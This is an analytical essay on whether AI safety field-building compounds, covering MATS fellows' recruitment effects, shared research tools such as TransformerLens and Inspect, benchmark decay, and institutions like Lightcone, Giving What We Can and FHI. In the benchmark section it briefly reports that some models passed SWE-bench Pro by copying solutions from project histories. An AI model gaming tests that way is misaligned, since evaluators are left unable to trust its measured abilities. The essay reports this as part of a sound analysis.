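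The current total is probably too low. Another reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years and guessed that the latest count might be missing a third to a half of the field. Kidd puts the total at 2,000 to 4,000. The estimates may differ partly because of whom each person counts, since AI companies employ many people who work on safety for some of their time.

Kidd would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would grow sixfold in that time.

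### Estimating the reproduction number

Whether MATS's returns compound depends on how many further researchers each alumnus brings into the field. Nobody has published this figure, but it can be roughly estimated from MATS's other numbers.

Alumni can bring people into the field by hiring them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 19 technical staff at Apollo, eight at Timaeus and two at Simplex, all founded by alumni. These three are among the better-known of the 30 initiatives, so the average initiative is probably smaller than Apollo.

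Alumni can also become mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a mentor takes on 1.2 fellows per cohort on average, or about seven over three years with two cohorts a year. MATS doesn't say how many alumni become mentors, at MATS or elsewhere, so the table uses a wide range.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average staff at each of 30 initiatives | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Jobs created per alumnus | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
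| Share of alumni who become mentors | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Fellows mentored per alumnus who stay in the field | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Share of these people who would not otherwise have entered | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| R | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

For a cohort of 120, this means about three further researchers in the low case, 19 in the middle case and 69 in the high case. Later rounds of recruitment raise the total by about a fifth in the middle case and more than double it in the high case. Even in the high case, R is well below 1, so MATS looks like a one-off multiplier that someone has to keep funding.

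The result is very uncertain. The table leaves out alumni who persuade friends, write for newcomers or run student groups, and it counts some people twice if alumni-founded organisations hire fellows whom other alumni mentored. Many alumni finished only a year or two ago and have had little time to recruit anyone.

A few people could also change the average. Kidd is a MATS alumnus, and if the programme would have trained a fifth fewer people without him, he is responsible for about 105 of its fellows. That alone would add about a third to the number of people reached in the middle case. Former MATS staff have also helped relaunch a similar fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. One such success can matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a survey of a hundred alumni could easily miss it.

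Founders as a group probably have an R above 1 on the more optimistic assumptions, but most of the people they hire don't found anything. Apollo's 19 employees will contribute to compounding only if some of them start organisations, train newcomers or persuade others to join. A track for founders makes more sense as a way to compound if its graduates produce more founders.

The field's growth rate gives a rough upper limit on how many newcomers each researcher brings in. If researchers already in the field were responsible for all of its growth, each would bring in an average of 0.75 newcomers over three years at 25% annual growth, or 1.2 at 40%, ignoring people who leave. The real number must be lower, because some people join after using a chatbot or reading the news, and others because a government has created a new institute.

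### Comparing fellows with near misses

A controlled comparison could replace much of this guesswork. No AI safety training programme seems to have published one, although MATS and its competitors already have most of the data they would need.

The simplest fair test would be for MATS to admit strong applicants by lottery. MATS could also compare the last people it accepted with the first it turned down, and see how many in each group were working in AI safety 18 months later. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are usually very similar, so a large gap between their later careers probably comes from the programme. Economists call the more formal version of this comparison a regression discontinuity.

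MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process, and the results support such a comparison. The information in fellows' applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them in three successive cohorts, so the exact order of applicants near the cut-off must be partly luck.

In summer 2026, MATS had about 63 people on its waiting list. If none of them had later got a place, comparing them with the 120 accepted could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups, such as 80% against 60%. Pooling several cohorts could reveal a smaller gap. However, this would measure the benefit to borderline applicants, and the programme may help its strongest fellows more or less than that.

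Kidd supports independent evaluation but questions how much a randomised trial would help. Results would take 6 to 18 months, and nobody can directly observe whether a fellow has reduced existential risk. Those are good reasons not to expect a final verdict, but evaluators could still find out whether rejected applicants enter the field anyway, which is the most important unknown in both the cost estimates and R.

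*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career scientists in the Netherlands who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. The winners received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years, but the study found no evidence that this was because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Winning itself seemed to help, and some of those who narrowly missed out applied less often afterwards. If MATS works in a similar way, it could greatly improve its fellows' careers while doing much less for the field as a whole.

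### Recruits who build more capable AI

Training can also do harm if the people trained go on to capabilities work, research that makes AI systems more powerful. In MATS's own career data, about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% were doing alignment research and 1.4% were working on capabilities, or about 56 to 1. The capabilities share may have risen since then, or alumni who had moved to capabilities work may have been less willing to answer the survey.

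Defenders reply that each recruit makes more difference in safety because it is a much smaller field. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), Kidd estimated that one safety researcher offsets 5 to 10 capabilities researchers. A later comment from MATS under the Coefficient Giving essay put the number closer to 100. By any of these figures, a ratio of eight to one is easily good enough.

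Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrated the point with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra capabilities researchers might also shorten the time left for safety work. If five years remain and 5% more capabilities researchers make progress 5% faster, safety researchers lose about three months, but 1,500 of them still complete 43% more work than 1,000 would have done in the full five years.

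This calculation treats everyone on each side as interchangeable, which may be its weakest assumption. One exceptional capabilities researcher could matter more than a hundred typical ones. The calculation also assumes that safety work is easy to recognise. Some methods that make today's AI systems behave better also make them more useful and profitable, and one critic argued that these methods may fail on much more powerful systems. People who work on them count on the safety side of MATS's ratio even if they speed up AI development.

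A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* gave a cautionary example from recruitment workshops that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, ran between 2018 and 2020. The participant whom the commenter most clearly influenced began with little interest in AI safety and decided to work on it, but a few months later left a job outside AI to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but described multiplier effects as "low-information, high-leverage bets". A recruiter may spend a few hours with someone and has little idea what they will do over the next ten years.

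Recruits can also stay in safety but work on less important problems. Critics in the same discussion thought that newer MATS fellows understood less about existential risk than earlier ones, and that the programme had moved towards easier problems. Kidd replied that fellows' technical ability had risen and that admission had become more competitive, with the acceptance rate falling from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. A lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that fellows are better, because it could also mean that more people want MATS on their CV.

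MATS reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. That doesn't strongly support either side, since the mentors also changed and may have wanted different things. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer outstanding fellows but also fewer very weak ones. If quality does decline with size, counting fellows overstates growth.

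### The founding of AI companies

One commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay argued that capacity building has probably done more harm than good so far, if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count among its results. Loosely speaking, all three companies grew out of efforts to interest people in existential risk.

The essay's author replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits as broadly, including the existence of a movement concerned with catastrophic risks. The author thinks that without that movement, AI might have arrived somewhat later, but people would have been less prepared for it. Another commenter agreed that benefits should be counted this way but still found it plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

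Symmetrical accounting is fair, but whether the total is positive depends on how much the companies' founders sped up AI development and how useful the extra time would have been. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement of either.

The history matters less for the next grant, because AI now attracts so much money and talent that one more training programme can't speed it up as much as a few founders could in 2010 or 2015. But the danger remains, especially for programmes that aim to produce founders. If one graduate in several hundred starts a company that substantially speeds up AI, the harm could outweigh the benefit from all the others.

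A possible safeguard is to look at what jobs a programme's recruits end up in. The commenter who agreed about the accounting suggested asking whether those jobs reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. MATS's headline figure of 80% in AI safety or security is too coarse for this test, because it combines people at independent non-profits with people at the companies that build the most powerful systems.

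### Research that attracts recruits

Research can also bring people into the field. The 2023 survey provides some evidence, since 61 of the answers named writing by Yudkowsky, Ord or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. All three were developing ideas about existential risk, and readers changed careers as a result.

Few authors can expect the same. According to the essay, a small number of works account for most of the influence, while an event or training programme can help its participants without being exceptionally good. An average workshop should therefore recruit more people than an average paper, even though the most influential book may have recruited more than any workshop.

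Research organisations also recruit through personal contact. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a student retreat and thinks that one conversation there probably led to his job at Redwood. Redwood later hosted him for MATS and then hired him. MATS needs working researchers to offer apprenticeships, and working with MATS let Redwood find a colleague without running the whole programme itself.

This complicates the essay's advice that many new hires at research organisations should do capacity building instead. If too many did, MATS would run short of good mentors. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field does too little capacity building, but would rather active researchers spent more of their time on it. Shlegeris encourages his staff to do so.

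A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a Redwood researcher spends a tenth of the year mentoring and takes on 2.4 fellows over two cohorts. If 80% stay in the field and a quarter of those would not otherwise have entered it, the researcher has given up about five weeks of work and helped add about half a researcher to the field. But MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in winter 2026, so another mentor might well have taken the same fellows. In that case, the gain is only what the fellows learn from the Redwood researcher beyond what they would have learned from the other mentor.

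## Shared research tools and collections

A researcher can also make other people more productive without recruiting or training anyone, by building a tool they all use. Suppose a software library takes one researcher a year to write and saves 50 users 5% of their time. Together they save 2.5 researcher-years every year, so after just under five months the library has saved as much time as it took to write.

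Somebody usually has to maintain the library, so it takes longer to save as much time as it uses. The table is again based on a library that takes one researcher-year to write and saves each user 5% of their time.

| Users | Payback with no upkeep | With a half-time maintainer | With a full-time maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 months | 2 years | Never |
| 50 | 4.8 months | 6 months | 8 months |
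| 200 | 1.2 months | 1.3 months | 1.3 months |

A library with 20 users saves them only as much time as a full-time maintainer spends on it, but with 200 users it saves far more. The basic case for sharing tools is that a library no single organisation could justify may be well worth maintaining for ten together.

### A higher level or faster growth

The library can quickly save more work than it took to build without being a compounding investment. If it makes every researcher in a field 5% more productive and the field grows by 25% a year, the field moves 2.6 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead stays the same however long the library lasts.

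If the deadline is near, a library that raises output immediately can add more than a small increase in the field's growth rate. Raising growth from 25% to 26% a year would take about six years to add as much to yearly output as the library adds at once.

The gain compounds only if users put some of the time they save into building more tools, or if the library brings more people into the field. Suppose the library stays useful for three years and saves 7.5 researcher-years. If users spend a tenth of that time building equally good tools, they produce three quarters of another library. The reproduction number is 0.75, and the process stops after the equivalent of four libraries, including the original.

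To keep it going, users would have to reinvest at least 13% of the time they save, or 27% if each tool lasts only 18 months. The required share probably rises over time, because people tend to build the most time-saving tools first.

Bringing in new people may be more promising. If the library attracts three researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, they add more capacity each year than the 2.5 researcher-years it saves its 50 users. Someone who merely switches from another library doesn't count as a new researcher.

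### TransformerLens

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained model's internal numbers to try to work out what procedure it has learned. TransformerLens lets them load an open language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can also edit, remove or replace any activation as the model runs.

In a common experiment, a researcher asks a model to complete one sentence about the country whose capital is Paris and another about the country whose capital is Rome, then copies an activation from the Rome run into the Paris run. If the answer changes from France to Italy, that activation probably carries information about the city. Without a library, the researcher would have to write separate code to read and change activations in each model.

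After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Neel Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library because the free tools available to independent researchers frustrated him. He credits the design to Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. He also wanted to make it easy for people outside large companies to enter the field. ARENA, a training course, now uses TransformerLens to teach interpretability.

Garcon led to TransformerLens, and other developers have built further tools on TransformerLens. One of these is InterpLens, which is meant to save researchers from writing hundreds of lines of analysis code for every new model. Tools have therefore led to new tools at least twice. This is consistent with compounding, but it doesn't show whether researchers reinvest anything like 13% of the time they save.

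The project's documentation lists eight research papers and posts that used the library. Nanda co-wrote five of them, and he might have done similar work with other code. One of the other three, by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, automates part of the search for the components behind a model's behaviour, so it is a research tool as well as a result. The list is a selection, so it is weak evidence of total use.

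Adoption of transformer-lens has grown. In September 2024, Snyk's *transformer-lens* page showed 90 contributors and 1,418 stars, which are bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Smithery, a directory of tools for AI agents, later listed more than 2,900 stars. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) page showed 19,350 downloads a week at the end of April.

Keeping the library useful has taken a lot of work. Bryce Meyer became its main maintainer in April 2024, at first part-time. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he reports merging about 30 proposed changes in the first month, many of which had been waiting for some time. He also found that earlier updates had broken some users' code.

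A deeper problem was the design, which required someone to rewrite every new type of model inside the library. Any mistake could make the copy behave differently from the original. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, says that support for new models "lagged behind the field" as a result. Version 3.0, released in April 2026 after more than a year of work, keeps each model's original code and connects to it through an adapter. It supports 48 model designs, up from about two dozen at the time of version 2.0.

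Jonah Larson had taken over from Meyer as main maintainer two months before the release. During the rewrite, an update on Manifund reported funding for full-time development until the end of the year, so TransformerLens belongs in the right-hand column of the payback table for at least part of its life. A few dozen regular users each saving 5% of their time would justify that cost. TransformerLens very probably has more regular users than that, but nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves them.

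### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released its evaluation framework, Inspect, as free software in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, any tools the model may use, and a scorer that grades the results. Researchers can change one part without changing the others, for example to give the same test to another company's model. Inspect also keeps detailed logs and can isolate the model's actions from the rest of the computer.

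A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. The UK AI Security Institute said at its launch that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* gives two examples of organisations adopting Inspect. Apollo Research tried it for three months, then dropped its own framework because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, built an open-source platform on Inspect for running larger tests and contributes code to Inspect itself.

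Apollo already had a working framework, so it would have run many of its evaluations without Inspect. It gained better features and no longer had to maintain its own code. METR's case is closer to compounding, because METR used one shared tool to build another. Inspect also has competitors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran the tests for its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* on a framework called Harbor and contributed fixes to it. If Inspect didn't exist, some of its users would probably share a similar framework instead.

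Inspect's download counts are large but hard to interpret. The *inspect-ai* page on pepy.tech shows 115.5 million downloads in total and 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. These include downloads by automated systems that reinstall the software every time they run. If a typical system does this 100 times a day, about 1,200 such systems would account for the whole monthly figure.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, but a few do most of the work. Ecosyste.ms counts 1,316 proposed code changes from the 15 most active accounts. About 1,000 of them came from three accounts, two of which appear to belong to Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. The Institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on 20 May and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September, and the version numbers imply a release about every three days.

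The number of maintainers hasn't grown as fast as the number of users. If Allaire and one or two others left, the hundreds of occasional contributors might not be able to replace them.

### Evidence from biology

Counts of users and downloads can't show what a field would have done without a tool. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, found a way to estimate this for biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines, check their identity and send them to any scientist who needs them.

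The checks matter because cell lines are easy to mix up. In the 1970s, researchers discovered that HeLa, an especially vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, casting doubt on decades of research.

Papers whose materials end up in a major collection get many more citations than similar papers, but this could be because collections acquire the most important materials. Furman and Stern therefore looked for materials that had moved for reasons unrelated to their importance. They found three specialised collections that had gone to the American Type Culture Collection, the world's largest centre. Two moved because their host institutions were short of money, and the third because the scientist who ran it changed jobs.

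They linked the materials to 108 papers and matched each paper with a similar one from the same journal and year. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how yearly citations changed in the two groups after the move while adjusting for each paper's age and the calendar year. This removes any fixed advantage that the linked papers had from the start. That advantage was large, amounting to 112% more citations in one of their estimates.

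The deposit itself raised citations by 57% to 135%, depending on the model. Citations showed no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move, which makes it more likely that the move caused the increase. The estimates also held up when Furman and Stern left out the matched papers and used only differences in when the materials moved.

In the first years, deposited work received about 40% more citations than it otherwise would have, and after ten years it received more than 125% more. The growing percentage may reflect compounding, or it may only mean that scientists forgot the deposited work more slowly. Suppose that, without being deposited, a paper would have had ten citations a year at first and four a year a decade later. A 40% increase adds four citations a year at first, and a 125% increase adds five a year a decade later, so the number of extra citations hardly changes even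 though the percentage triples.

The early figure is also the relevant one for a field with a five-year deadline. The benefits can take a long time to arrive, as they did with one of the centre's great successes. In the late 1960s, scientists found a heat-resistant microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring and deposited it there, though nobody had a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it in developing the standard method for copying DNA, which won him a Nobel Prize.

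Furman and Stern found that citations to closely related papers by the same authors rose after the deposit. Those citations should have fallen if scientists had merely switched from citing one paper to citing another. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time also rose by 98%. *How research goes viral* (Dizikes, 2012) puts the gain at 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones. Readers may have been less willing to trust results from lesser-known journals until they could check the materials.

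The collection also looks like good value. Furman and Stern assumed that a deposit costs $10,000, the top of the range they found, and compared this with a low estimate of $2,887 of research funding per citation.

| Type of paper | Extra citations over five years | Cost of each extra citation |
|---|---|---|
| From a biology department outside the top ten | 9.7 | $1,031 |
| From a top-ten department | 16.7 | $599 |
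| From the deposited papers in the study | 41.0 | $244 |

Even in the least favourable row, a deposit generates citations at about a third of the cost of new research. But the comparison is for adding an item to an existing centre, so it doesn't show that founding a new centre would be equally cheap.

The study can't show that biology as a whole produced more. A scientist who built on a deposited cell line might otherwise have written an equally good paper about something else, and Furman and Stern could test only for the most obvious substitutes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The evidence comes from one institution and three collections, most of it from the early 1980s.

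A similar study of AI safety tools looks feasible. Inspect Evals has added more than 200 tests since 2024, and researchers could compare how often people used each one before and after it was added. They would need tests whose date of addition depended on something unrelated to their popularity, such as a volunteer's schedule.

### How benchmarks wear out

A frozen cell line can stay useful for decades, but tools for studying AI go out of date with the systems they were made for. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to measure their models' coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 software developers helped make the set, and three of them checked each problem.

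OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public code that companies also use as training data, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

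Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could hardly score above 84%.

The benchmark had those flaws from the start, but they mattered little when models solved a third of the problems. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and most of the remaining problems were probably unsolvable by fair means. The benchmark lost its value partly because it stayed the same while the models improved.

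OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public problems are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the problems work properly, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed dozens of broken ones, perhaps because some tests accepted incomplete answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

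Frameworks seem to last longer than the tests that run on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with tools from the Inspect framework, and can use the same tools for whatever replaces that benchmark. But frameworks need upkeep. Epoch made four rounds of changes to its version of the benchmark between 12 February and 6 March 2026, and one of them raised scores so much that Epoch had to retest important models.

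A funder comparing projects could account for these lifetimes. If 50 users each save 5% of their time, a benchmark that lasts 18 months saves 3.75 researcher-years and a framework that lasts five years saves 12.5, before subtracting time spent on upkeep. Short-lived tools can still be worth making, as long as nobody expects them to provide benefits for years.

### When software becomes cheap

AI systems now do some of the work of building and maintaining these tools. Larson is developing a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft the adapter for a new type of model, and hopes eventually to automate the whole job. That would reduce the maintenance work that has burdened TransformerLens for years. If AI agents also do research with such libraries, each improvement will have more users.

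If AI makes software so easy to write that any researcher can get a private substitute for the shared library in an afternoon, the library saves much less time. Suppose the time needed to write the library and the time it saves both fall by a factor of ten. The library still makes up for the time spent writing it in just under five months, but it now saves only a quarter of a researcher-year each year, so it is no longer an important project.

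Exponential progress in AI may also make it better to wait than to build a tool by hand now. Suppose that a year from now, AI will cut the work of writing the library from a researcher-year to a tenth of that, and the library will still save users as much time. One researcher who starts today will finish in 12 months. If the same researcher waits a year, the library will be ready only about five weeks later. Starting now saves the 50 users an extra 0.25 researcher-years but takes 0.9 researcher-years more work, so waiting is better.

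Four people who start today can finish in three months, more than nine months earlier than if they waited. Their users gain about 1.9 researcher-years for the same 0.9 researcher-years of additional work, so this team should start now. Expected reductions in the work required therefore count most against starting slow projects now, and hardly at all against starting a tool that people need this month and can have next month.

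AI has so far done less to reduce the effort of checking that a tool works. In OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher who reviewed their findings identified 200 broken problems. Experienced engineers, with five assigned to each problem, identified 249 from the same initial list. OpenAI says that AI has made such flaws much easier to find, but it still used both methods.

Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from people its maintainers have approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) page. The page gives no reason, but when anyone can produce code in minutes, reviewing it can easily take longer than writing it. A shared version of a test that researchers all trust would still be valuable even if the code took no effort to write, because nobody could compare scores from fifty private versions.

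## Institutions: Lightcone, Giving What We Can and the Future of Humanity Institute

An institution can hold people, tools and money together for decades, which gives its returns more time to compound. It can also grow in the wrong direction, or close before its work produces benefits.

Three institutions with a shared history show both risks. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005, and its staff helped start a blog that led to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian non-profit, now runs LessWrong. Toby Ord, later a senior researcher at FHI, founded Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

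### Choosing what to grow

*Compounding Resource X*, written by a member of Lightcone's staff, recommends looking for a resource that compounds and is enough to win. Lightcone was trying to deliver a billion dollars' worth of value, and the author's colleague Jacob Lagerros used to ask how it would get there. The author argues that an organisation with that goal should either already be producing millions of dollars of value a month or be able to point to the part of its plan that compounds. Otherwise its strategy probably isn't very good.

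Without growth, $2 million a month would take almost 42 years to add up to a billion dollars, and the essay is about a disaster that AI might cause in 10 to 40 years.

The author then considers what people worried about AI could accumulate, and rules out committed people and money because the real shortage is knowledge of what to do with them. Extra money tends to pay for poorly defined jobs, or for independent researchers who get little feedback and eventually burn out.

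Knowledge compounds slowly. Facts about one snail make other snails easier to understand, but there are soon too many facts for people to search for connections. Academics speed this up by summarising, citing and teaching, but the author thinks this isn't enough.

The first of the two remaining candidates is good habits of thought that people keep testing against reality. Researchers who notice which of their habits produce results can teach those habits to others, who may improve on them. The author admits that this doesn't compound automatically, because someone may find one better way of working and never find another, in which case the gain is a one-off multiplier.

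The second is coordination capital, meaning the relationships, skills and reputations that let people act together, such as to persuade companies to stop publishing AI advances. The author cites the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that influence grows when people use it successfully. American presidents who get laws through Congress, for example, find it easier to get more through. But groups may coordinate for opposite purposes, and people who lose out may organise against them. Someone who goes to Washington to reduce the risk from AI may also end up thinking mainly about whether China will get it first.

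The author's underlying worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. Members and money are easy to count, but nobody has a unit for good thinking or coordination, so nobody can check whether either is doubling. The essay also concludes that LessWrong should do more of what it was already doing, only faster and better. This conclusion is convenient for the author, who works there, though it could still be right.

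### How Lightcone measures its results

Most of the results Lightcone Infrastructure reports for 2025 measure attention. LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views. The website for the *AI 2027* scenario, which Lightcone helped build, had about 5 million users and 10 million views. Lightcone claims around 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact. It thinks the attention probably did good, but calls this "certainly not obvious".

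Lightcone estimates the value of those 10 million views by comparing them with advertising. Buying that many visits at $2 each would have cost $20 million, while the whole project cost about $750,000. But advertisements on the same pages would have earned only about $2 per thousand views, or $20,000. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, so advertising prices can't show whether Lightcone produces millions of dollars of value a month. Lightcone treats these comparisons as rough checks.

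LessWrong's growth rate is also unclear. Lightcone reports about 65% more sessions and views than in the previous year, but its earlier estimate was around 20 million views a year, which makes 22 million an increase of only 10%. The difference may come from how Lightcone counted.

The table shows how much this matters for the billion-dollar target. Lightcone estimated that attracting LessWrong's audience through advertising would cost between $4 million and $40 million a year, and the table uses that estimate as the site's value.

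| Yearly growth | Time to reach $1 billion, starting at $4 million a year | Starting at $40 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 years | 25 years |
| 10% | 34 years | 13 years |
| 65% | 10 years | 6 years |

At 65% growth, even the low estimate reaches that level in ten years. However, one year of growth doesn't establish a trend, and some of the new readers come from chatbots, which send hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day. Those readers arrive because more people use AI, and they would keep arriving even if no reader recommended the site.

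People posted more than three times as much new material to LessWrong in 2025 as in the year before, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, which left moderators with more to reject. Judging the forum by submissions would therefore overstate its growth.

Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency, produced a more useful increase. In November 2025, 41 writers stayed at Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference campus in Berkeley, and published something every day. They wrote 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts that month, and readers gave their posts an average score of 50, compared with 27.8 for the rest. For this to compound, the writers would have to keep posting after they went home and attract others.

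Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference campus, has a better measure of value because it has paying customers. Lightcone asked organisations it knew the most they would pay to hold an event there, and used the answers to estimate that the campus provides about $4.1 million of value a year, compared with running costs of about $3.6 million. That makes it a worthwhile service, but it can hold only a limited number of events.

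Lightcone also uses the 2023 survey of people working on global catastrophic risks. In response to a question that listed possible influences by name, people mentioned Lightcone's projects about 55 times, or 6.8 times per $1 million Lightcone had spent. The figure for 80,000 Hours was 6.4. The difference is about three mentions, which is too small to show which is the better investment.

Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who used to evaluate Lightcone, thinks LessWrong has been strongly positive for AI safety. He also warns that the survey is a poor way to detect harm, because it went to people whose careers had turned out well. He suspects that extra money does less for LessWrong than its past success suggests, since its users write most of the content. One donor who credits the forum with much of their education expects it to matter less in future because people can now discuss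 advanced AI in many other places.

### Giving What We Can's membership since 2009

Ord, writing for Forethought, cites Giving What We Can as an example of "compounding growth". He says it has passed 10,000 members and had thousands of times the impact he could have had alone.

Giving What We Can grew from 23 members in November 2009 to more than 4,000 ten years later, according to Giving What We Can (2019). It had 391 members at the end of 2013, according to its review of 2014, and 1,118 in June 2015, according to its *Highlights from 2015*. Membership had passed 7,000 by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022), and Giving What We Can's *A big milestone* (2025) announced the 10,000th pledge in August 2025.

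| Period | Members at start and end | Growth a year | New members a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 to December 2013 | 23 to 391 | 99% | 90 |
| December 2013 to June 2015 | 391 to 1,118 | 102% | 490 |
| June 2015 to November 2019 | 1,118 to 4,000 | 34% | 660 |
| November 2019 to March 2022 | 4,000 to 7,000 | 28% | 1,300 |
| March 2022 to August 2025 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 11% | 870 |

If membership grew exponentially, the third column would be constant. Membership roughly doubled each year on average until 2015 and has grown more slowly in every period since. Rounding in some of the counts can't explain the slowdown. If growth had stayed at 28% after March 2022, there would have been more than 16,000 members by August 2025.

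Giving What We Can's early membership growth looked exponential at the time. In *Happy Birthday, Giving What We Can!*, written for the charity's fifth birthday, Dale fitted a curve that grew by 73.1% a year and joked that everyone on Earth would be a member in about 30 years. At that rate, the charity would have had about 290,000 members by August 2025.

One reader of the post suggested that members were telling their friends, who told their own friends. A member of the charity's staff replied that this had happened much less than they expected, because people find the subject hard to raise. The staff thought a better explanation was a step change after the charity began hiring in 2012.

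Early on, a new website doubled Giving What We Can's traffic, and coverage on the BBC and American public radio increased it further, but hardly anyone joined as a result. Membership grew rapidly after the staff began writing individually to interested people, often discussing their doubts at length. This growth depends on staff time, so it compounds only if new members pay for more staff or do some of the recruiting themselves.

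Campaigns also mattered. Of the 589 people who joined in the year to June 2015, 223 joined in December and January, around the time of a pledge drive. But staff effort can't have been the only cause, because recruitment fell by only about a quarter after the charity's parent organisation stopped concentrating on it in January 2017.

Even if existing Giving What We Can members had recruited everyone who joined since March 2022, each would have brought in only about one person every ten years. Over a lifetime pledge that could add up to an R above 1, as it did for Feynman diagrams, but it would be far too slow for anyone with a near deadline. When Giving What We Can received its 10,000th pledge, it toasted "a million and beyond". At 11% growth a year, reaching a million members would take about 45 years.

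### Pledges and donations

Giving What We Can exists to move money to effective charities, and its member count measures only part of that. It estimated that between 45% and 80% of the members who had joined before 2014 kept their pledge that year. They gave $2.44 million, about half of which they would not otherwise have donated. Only $528,000 of that additional money went to the charities Giving What We Can rated highest, or about $1,350 per member.

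The total pledged overstates Giving What We Can's impact even more. By November 2019, members had promised more than $1.5 billion over their lifetimes and given more than $125 million. A recruiter could meet a pledge target just as easily by signing up people who already gave a tenth of their income, or people who would soon stop giving.

Giving What We Can deserves credit for publishing figures that make its headline look worse. It may also be excellent value without compounding. In an appeal for its 2016 budget, it estimated that each dollar it spent would move $103 to top charities, after allowing for what members would have given anyway. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, each dollar would still move about $10.

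### Nineteen years of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom, in the early years and around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. On those figures, its staff grew by roughly 19% a year.

FHI's early output was large for a small team. In less than two years it produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. But Sandberg, who joined in 2006, thinks researchers did a fair amount of this work to satisfy funders. FHI was short of money and had to take on less relevant projects for the income, so its publication count overstated its progress on the questions it was meant to study.

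FHI's best-known work, *Superintelligence*, began in 2009 as a chapter on AI in Bostrom's planned book on existential risks. The chapter outgrew the rest of the book and became a bestseller in 2014. Funding rose sharply afterwards. In 2017, Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team.

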